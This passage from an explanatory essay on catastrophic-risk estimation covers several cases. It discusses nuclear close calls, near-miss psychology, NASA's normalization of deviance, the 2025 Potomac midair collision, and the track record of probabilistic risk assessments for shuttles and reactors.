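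Baum and colleagues covered all types of nuclear war with 14 scenarios. Some begin with a deliberate first strike, and in others a country strikes first because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They also collected 60 historical incidents, including the bombings of 1945, but gave no probability of war because they thought estimating one would take too much guesswork. Their list shows how much a count depends on what people include. Besides B-59 and Able Archer, it has an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist.

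| Model | What it covers | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | War between the US and Russia after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Major nuclear war of any kind | About 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | War between the US and Russia after a false alarm | Up to 7% |
| Baum and colleagues | Any nuclear war between states | No estimate |

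### Luck or safeguards?

Baum and colleagues didn't rate how close each incident came to nuclear war because experts disagree about it. They cite Lewis and others (2014), who argue that many incidents came quite close, and Tertrais (2017), who argues that none since 1945 has come close. Two political scientists had an older debate about a similar issue. Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the chance of nuclear war almost zero, and Scott Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could still cause a nuclear war.

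Events on the same day as the B-59 encounter show why both sides can find support in the record. An American spy plane got lost and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles went to protect it. Hellman quotes Sagan's view that only the individual pilots' discipline then controlled those weapons. The Soviet fighters never reached the spy plane, so nobody found out whether that discipline would have held.

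About an hour later, a Soviet missile shot down another American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy changed his mind. His decision is evidence that leaders can hold back when war is close, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the agreed plan was to attack.

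The absence of nuclear war limits how much anyone can attribute to luck. Suppose one historian thinks each close call had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, and another thinks the chance was 1%. Surviving one close call favours the second historian by only about 2 to 1, but surviving ten does so by more than 900 to 1. It is therefore very hard to believe that the world has survived ten close calls that each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war. It could easily have survived one or two such close calls, and even one would matter more than dozens of false alarms that officers quickly dismissed.

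Data on how far false alarms got would be better evidence. If 1,000 alarms led to a first conference, 100 to a second and 10 to a third, each of the first two conferences would be stopping about nine in ten, and a president who was no more careful would launch after about one of those 10. If only one of the 1,000 reached the second conference and none reached the third, the safeguards would look much stronger. Realistic drills could also help show whether other officers in the same position would have made the same decision.

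Nobody has such a record for the final decision to launch. Hellman suggests using war games, some of which have ended in global nuclear war. These games can show planners routes to escalation they had missed. But players know that nobody will die, so how often they launch is a poor guide to how often real leaders would.

### Close calls that stay secret

US law requires nuclear plants to report many kinds of fault, and the NRC's programme received 165 such reports in 2024. These reports usually leave out the failure of one part of a system that has a backup. No similar system publishes every nuclear weapons incident. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) notes that little public data exists on how often American alarms reached each level of conference, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents. We would most need these figures to judge whether luck or safeguards prevented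 a disaster.

Missing incidents affect the two methods very differently. If secrecy hid half of 50 near misses, the counting formula's estimate would fall only from 1.19% to 1.14% a year. But if we estimate each incident's risk separately, including one secret incident with a 25% chance of disaster would add 0.3 percentage points to the average yearly risk. The public record also covers some countries better than others. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the American incidents because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it closely.

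New evidence sometimes makes the past look less dangerous. President Truman claimed in 1952 that he had used an ultimatum to force Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but later research found no sign that he had issued one. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan seem to come from confusion over the term "nuclear submarine", which can simply mean a nuclear-powered one.

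The Cuban crisis, however, looked worse as more information came out. Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers had at first favoured. The report about B-59's torpedo came ten years later. A count of the known close calls in 1990 would have left out both.

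## Do people and institutions learn from near misses?

Even a complete public list of close calls would help only if people drew the right lessons from it. After a near miss, people know both that something went wrong and that no disaster followed. In several experiments, the second fact made them less careful.

### Credit for good luck

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, that they had led to a failure, or that the mission had escaped failure with the help of luck. The manager got about the same ratings for the lucky escape as for the success, and only failure changed the ratings significantly. An organisation that judges managers this way gives them little reason to find out how close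 they came to failing.

Dillon and Tinsley then had students operate a simulated Mars rover for money. All the students saw data on past failures, but only some read an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it made riskier choices.

This can be rational, since surviving a near miss can be evidence that a system is sturdy. But when Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation, they found that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure had become less probable. Asking people for probabilities could therefore miss the change. A launch manager might put the chance of failure at 5% both before and after a near miss, and be well calibrated each time, but stop ordering extra inspections.

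Near misses seem to make even risk professionals less cautious. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports research on members of the public and on professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to a summary from Newswise, people in both groups who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. Pilots may have a similar problem. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes evidence that they judge past decisions partly by their outcomes.

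### Disasters that almost happened

People can also come away from a near miss more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise, for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

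Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones. Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. A resident who remembers only that her street was undamaged sees a resilient near miss, and may decide that the city can cope with hurricanes. If she also learns that the previous day's winds would have torn off her roof, she sees a vulnerable one, and has a reason to leave next time. Dillon thinks near misses change people's sense of how bad the danger is more than their sense of how likely it is.

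Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was significantly lower after the fire, but were more likely to say they planned to take each of nine precautions. They may have been right on both counts, because a fire burns fuel that could have fed the next one. But people don't always carry out such plans.

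### What twenty quiet days can hide

In most of these experiments, people read about a near miss, but in daily life they often have to work out the risk from a series of occasions on which nothing happened. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how learning from experience affects people's choices. Half of their 100 students read a description of two gambles, including the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

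In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The rare loss influenced the second group much less.

They had pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times, about seven or eight times per button. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷).

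Rarer events are even easier to miss. Suppose 1,000 people each live through 20 days, and something bad has a 1% chance of happening on each day, independently for each person. On average, the results would be:

| Times a person sees the event | Number of people | Frequency in that person's experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 818 | 0% |
| Once | 165 | 5% |
| Twice or more | 17 | 10% or more |

Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1% daily risk of some event for 20 days. The average frequency they observe is 1%, which is correct. But 82% of them never see the event (0.99²⁰), and the rest see it at least five times as often as the true rate. A typical person who trusts her own experience will therefore underestimate the risk, even if her memory is perfect. She would do better to use the rule of three, by which 20 days without the event are compatible with a daily risk of up to about 15%.

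Later researchers disagreed about how much of the effect comes from small samples. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain nearly all of it, because people had chosen sensibly given what they had seen. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It confirmed that people choose differently when they learn from experience rather than from a description, and that small samples are the largest cause. But some of the difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly, so missing the rare event can't explain all of it.

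Sharing experience helps with small samples. If ten people in the example above pool their records, the chance that none of them has seen the event falls from 82% to 13%, and with 50 people it falls to about 0.004%. Institutions therefore have good reason to collect reports of near misses, including faults that could lead to a terminal catastrophe.

### How NASA got used to damage

An institution can collect plenty of reports and still get used to the problems they describe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People accept a small departure from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard against which they judge the next one.

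Her main example was the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping. The engineers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that it had eaten into one. After studying the damage and running tests, they concluded that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint. There was also a second ring behind the first, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When they found worse damage after later flights, they explained and accepted that too.

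Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, recording each problem and justifying each decision to fly. This is more worrying than recklessness, because stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have helped.

A shuttle's safe return with a damaged O-ring showed that the booster joint could survive that much damage under the conditions of that flight. In January 1986, Challenger was due to launch in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against it, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Their managers overruled them. A joint failed during the launch and all seven astronauts died.

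When the engineers discussed whether cold made the damage worse, they compared only the flights with damaged rings. Some of these had been warm and some cool, so the pattern was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four of the coolest flights, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. The near misses were strong evidence that temperature mattered, but only when compared with the uneventful flights.

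NASA redesigned the joint but later grew used to a different kind of damage. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank on most launches, although the design rules prohibited debris from hitting the shuttle. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to see foam strikes mainly as damage to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Two launches later a similar piece hit Columbia's left wing. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

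The board that investigated the accident concluded that its organisational causes were "rooted in the Space Shuttle Program's history and culture" (quoted in a NASA history volume, 2006). Peter Madsen, a business professor, has studied that culture since the accident. Design World reports that he and his colleagues found that people at NASA were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

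### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines have more flights to learn from than NASA had, and more than one company can learn from each mistake. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines became safer after near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* explains that they did, but only when the near miss fit a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before.

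Researchers have cited a landing at Burbank, California, as an example of what airlines can overlook. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in fast and steeply, ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had used this kind of "slam dunk" approach successfully before. Investigators thought the accident probably would not have happened on a longer runway, so earlier successes elsewhere may have made the approach look safer than it was.

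A terminal catastrophe can't meet the second condition, because no one can point to an earlier one. People may be able to point to smaller accidents, as a reactor engineer can after a partial meltdown, but they have to persuade others that the same fault could cause something much worse.

It can also be unclear whether a near miss is a sign of danger or of skill. The researchers cited a month of data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

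| Airport | Times within three seconds | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The researchers asked whether Atlanta was more likely to have a collision in future or was better at handling aircraft close together. Claims Journal says that Atlanta's aircraft came this close 31% more often than Minneapolis's, but by these figures the rate per interaction was about 11% lower. Memphis had by far the highest rate, though it was based on only five events. To answer the researchers' question, someone would have to examine what the pilots and controllers did in those last three seconds.

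### Warnings over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, described it as the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001 in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

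The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the Potomac and passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter over the bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have had only about 75 feet between it and a jet on the normal approach. The collision happened at about 278 feet. Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the agency's analysis, which describes several records of earlier close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters:

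| Record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
| Automatic risk detection | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

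(The radar analysis also gives an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet. That fits about 62 months of data, not the 86 in the stated period, so the coverage may have had gaps.)

Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably not close to a collision. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the airspace, had not used the radar data to track close encounters before the accident. Its automatic system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and classed none of the reports as a near midair collision.

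Control tower staff had seen the problem much earlier. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why it wasn't adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used "hotspot" for places where aircraft might collide on the ground.

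Homendy uses Vaughan's idea to explain how flying there had changed. Controllers often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for avoiding other aircraft by sight. Pilots were supposed to find the other aircraft before asking to do this, but an Army instructor admitted he sometimes answered before seeing it, if he knew it was far away. Controllers came to rely on this arrangement because it usually worked. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller he had the traffic in sight, but the crew showed no sign of knowing they were about to collide.

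The controllers also had an alarm, which sounded before the collision. By one estimate, 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance, so a controller who has heard hundreds of them has learned that they usually don't matter. Discounting them is often sensible, but it can slow the controller's response to an alarm that does matter.

### When somebody has to respond

Aviation's best-known system for sharing reports of near misses exists partly because one airline's warning didn't reach another airline's pilots. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so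 that pilots don't have to report to the agency that can punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

Protecting people who report helps, but it wasn't enough at Reagan airport. Controllers there filed 520 reports through a similar programme between January 2011 and August 2023, and said they felt comfortable using it. Some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. The FAA received the controllers' reports, but its managers didn't have to show that they had dealt with the danger the reports described.

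The Army had almost the opposite problem. Its pilots said they could raise concerns with their commanders, but those in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The Army also had no programme for checking helicopter flight data. Such a programme would probably have shown that crews often flew too high on these routes. Homendy cites research in which pilots' reasons for not reporting included the effort and doubt that anything would change.

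Many helicopter operators didn't know they had been in a close call. An airliner's crew could get an automatic collision warning to climb or descend because of a helicopter, while the helicopter's crew heard nothing. When one operator learned that its aircraft had triggered such warnings, it changed its procedures. This is a single case, but it suggests some organisations will act on a near miss if someone tells them about it.

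Someone also has to judge the near miss by what could have happened. American nuclear regulators do this by calculating how likely an incident was to damage a reactor's core. The FAA's reviewers had no such calculation, and according to Homendy's analysis, they could disagree about how likely a collision had been. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

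Independent investigators can criticise an agency without having to defend its earlier decisions, but they can't make it act. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to use them as case studies in training controllers. The FAA offered other training instead, and in 2023 the NTSB closed the recommendation, judging the FAA's response unacceptable. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations as a contributing factor in the 2025 accident.

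The FAA acted much faster after people died. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 near the airport whenever aircraft were using the runway involved. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether, almost 12 years after the near miss that led controllers to suggest the removal.

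## How accurate have calculated probabilities of disaster been?

Engineers can calculate a risk from the parts of a system, without waiting for a near miss. When society survives the disaster, as it does a shuttle crash or a reactor meltdown, people can later compare the calculation with what happened. In the best-documented cases the official figure was too low, usually because the analysts had left something out and sometimes because managers had ignored the data.

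### From failed pumps to a meltdown

The standard method for calculating the probability of a disaster is *probabilistic risk assessment*. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full such assessment for nuclear power plants, explains the two kinds of diagram it uses. An *event tree* starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A *fault tree* is used to calculate the chance of failure at each branch. It starts with the failed system and works backwards to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could have caused the failure.

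Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a single valve sticks. Each pump fails one time in 100, independently, and the valve sticks one time in 10,000. Then

chance that cooling fails ≈ (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, that should cause a meltdown by this route about once in five million years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies for thousands of routes.

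Multiplying the probabilities of independent failures quickly produces very small numbers. In 1966 General Electric estimated that one of its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares this with the case of the Fukushima plant in Japan, where a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once in 2011. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

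Modern assessments allow for shared causes, but analysts can only include a cause they have thought of, and they need some idea of how often it occurs. For example, they have records of too few giant tsunamis to know their rate well.

### One in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

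The data supported the engineers. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed flight the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

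Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied similarly. Management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is enough for 500 missions by one engine. That gave about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the faults that engineers knew about but hadn't fixed.

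The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two of them.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |
| NASA's 2009 model, for the shuttle as it then was | 1 in 85 |
| NASA's 2011 estimate for the first flight, in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

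Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle. Exactly two losses would be about 260,000 times as probable at the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight as at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the managers were plainly wrong. But two losses would be about as probable at a risk of 1 in 50, so the record only roughly supports the engineers' estimate.

Hamlin, Canga and colleagues gave the 1 in 85 figure in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, with a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and noted that it agreed well with the flight history. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because NASA built the model after both accidents, when the analysts already knew about burning O-rings and falling foam.

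*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) then used a version of the model to calculate the risk of earlier flights. The risk hardly changed for the better over the first 25 flights and fell mainly after the two disasters, once NASA knew what to fix. At one point it rose by about 80%, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the shuttle.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A press report on collectSPACE gave a higher risk, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. These may be overestimates, because at a steady 1 in 12, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

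To estimate what a detailed assessment would have shown just before Challenger's last flight, Benjamin and colleagues took the hindsight model and removed what the two accidents had taught. By their calculation, the true risk was about five times what the assessment would have shown. The managers were wrong by a factor of over 1,000, which is too much to explain by a subtle flaw in a fault tree. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, an early study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about 1 time in 40. NASA set this aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as a matter of "engineering judgment".

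Jones traces this attitude to a calculation that seemed too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, NASA's analysts put the chance of success at under 5%. The agency's head thought such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the work. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon six times without losing anyone in space, which seemed to show that the analysts had been wrong. They may have been, but Jones also thinks that fear of disaster, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad, made everyone on Apollo unusually careful. Such care can prevent the predicted failures and so make a sound estimate look wrong.

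### How many meltdowns have there been?

The *Reactor Safety Study*, a three-year project by 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team admitted that they couldn't prove they had covered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. After a critical review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figures reliable. Soon afterwards, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island.

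People disagree about which accidents to count when comparing the prediction with the record. Raju includes every commercial reactor in which a significant amount of fuel melted. This adds two little-known French accidents and one in East Germany, and counts Fukushima three times because three reactors melted there. Benjamin and colleagues count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each. Apostolakis (2014) shows the result for American reactors alone in *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner.

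| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with Rasmussen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 10 times higher |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 8 times higher |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Apostolakis, United States only | 1 | 3,839 | 1 in 3,839 | 5 times higher |

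Every count is above the prediction, but the higher counts are stronger evidence against it. If Rasmussen's figure had been right for reactors worldwide, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, but only about a one in 7,000 chance of six or more.

Rasmussen's team, however, studied only American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl and the two French reactors were of different types. The American record is therefore the fairest test, and its single accident is only weak evidence against Rasmussen's figure, which implied about a one-in-six chance of at least one accident by then.

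We can learn more from the causes of the accidents than from the totals. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Three Mile Island melted down largely because the control room's instruments didn't show operators what was wrong, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators did things that no existing analysis covered. Only Fukushima was caused by a kind of danger that analysts already knew about, and some would dispute even that. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. So the calculation may have been about right for the dangers it included, and most of the error may have come from those it left out, but nobody can conclude much from one accident.

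Apostolakis objects to dividing accidents by reactor-years because it treats a reactor of 1979 and one of today as interchangeable, even though operators and regulators changed a great deal after each accident. He compares it to calculating the risk of being president of the United States from past assassinations. Four assassinations in 211 years gives an annual risk of death of 1.9%, about 48 times a firefighter's, but nobody thinks a president with modern protection faces that risk. Assessments of 61 American reactors, mostly from after 2005, gave an average accident probability of about 1 in 21,000 per year, and Apostolakis thinks these assessments are a better guide to today's plants than the historical rate.

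Old accidents overstate the risk from a fault that someone has since fixed, but the argument for discounting old accidents can go too far. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) mentions experts who think each reactor is so unusual that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant. If no two reactors are comparable, an accident at one could never be evidence against a risk assessment of another.

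The NRC also maintains that risk assessments "do not make predictions". A very improbable accident doesn't prove an assessment wrong, just as a double six doesn't prove that dice are loaded. This holds for one accident at one plant, but across many plants a stated frequency implies how many accidents to expect, and enough accidents would refute it. Such a test would take a long time, because at the average frequency Apostolakis gives, 61 reactors would have one core-damage accident in about 350 years.

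Raju mainly disputed claims by the makers of newer reactors, who put the rate of core-damage accidents at between one and seven in ten million reactor-years. Starting with no preference among accident rates, and counting Fukushima only once, he calculated a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate was as low as one in ten million reactor-years. Allowing for large improvements over time, or for differences between regions, made no practical difference to his conclusion about the industry's record. But the accidents in that record happened in older designs, so it can't tell us how safe a new design is. The chance that Raju chose an unsuitable model or made a mistake in his calculation must also be vastly larger than 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

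### When the argument itself is wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium-7 that supplied much of the extra energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of skilled people getting a high-stakes calculation badly wrong. The designers knew the relevant physics but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin's theory was itself incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot. Errors can also be simple slips in calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece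 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A report that gives a catastrophe a one in a billion chance is therefore giving the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

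P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total probability of disaster is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same allowance for error, the total would still be one in a million.

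Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether one in 1,000 arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But many flawed papers still reach the right conclusion, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the world may take more care than most authors.

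The last term, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder. Changing it alone gives these results:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how dangerous something would be if we set aside our best reason for thinking it safe. For the shuttle, anyone who distrusted the managers could use Ullian's data on earlier rockets. Feynman's estimate of a 1 in 50 risk for each booster gives about 1 in 25 for a pair. Someone who was 90% sure that the managers were right should therefore still have put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 250 (0.1 × 1/25). For an unprecedented experiment, there is no similar record to use, so the number is a guess.

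Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two worries cancel. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument could be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

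A second, separate argument for safety can greatly lower the estimated risk. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million, and the total probability of disaster in the example falls to about one in 500 million. But physicists who trained on the same textbooks can make the same mistake, as programmers do when they write separate versions of the same software.

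### Safer through crashes

Airliners seem to be the main exception. Nobody could test one for a billion hours, yet catastrophic failures became extremely rare. In his 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that tests and calculations could never have established such reliability in advance. In his account, manufacturers achieved it by keeping much the same basic design for decades, flying it for an enormous number of hours, investigating the crashes and making small changes over time.

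The accidents in Downer's title are those that happen because experts believed something false for good reasons. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Many small cracks had joined up in a way that engineers did not expect, given the accepted understanding of metal fatigue. After the accident they knew to look for it. Downer thinks engineers can't learn from reactor accidents in this way, because reactors are too few and too varied, and their failures do too much harm. Learning this way is even less feasible for nuclear weapons.

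Rockets fit his account. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early records of the American Atlas and Delta rockets, the Soviet Soyuz family and the shuttle. In each case, the total risk halved about every 40 flights while engineers were still finding and removing unexpected faults. Delta had few unexpected faults left by its first flight because its designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor, which failed on five of its first ten launches.

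Risk analysts had given reasons to be less pessimistic well before Downer's book. Apostolakis lists dangers that analysts identified on paper, without needing a meltdown to reveal them. The *Reactor Safety Study* drew attention to small leaks and human error, which is roughly what went wrong at Three Mile Island four years later. Later assessments showed the importance of fires and earthquakes, and a French one found that reactors can be at significant risk even when shut down. But Apostolakis also lists improvements that the industry made only after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, including better operator training and plans for accidents that affect several reactors at once.

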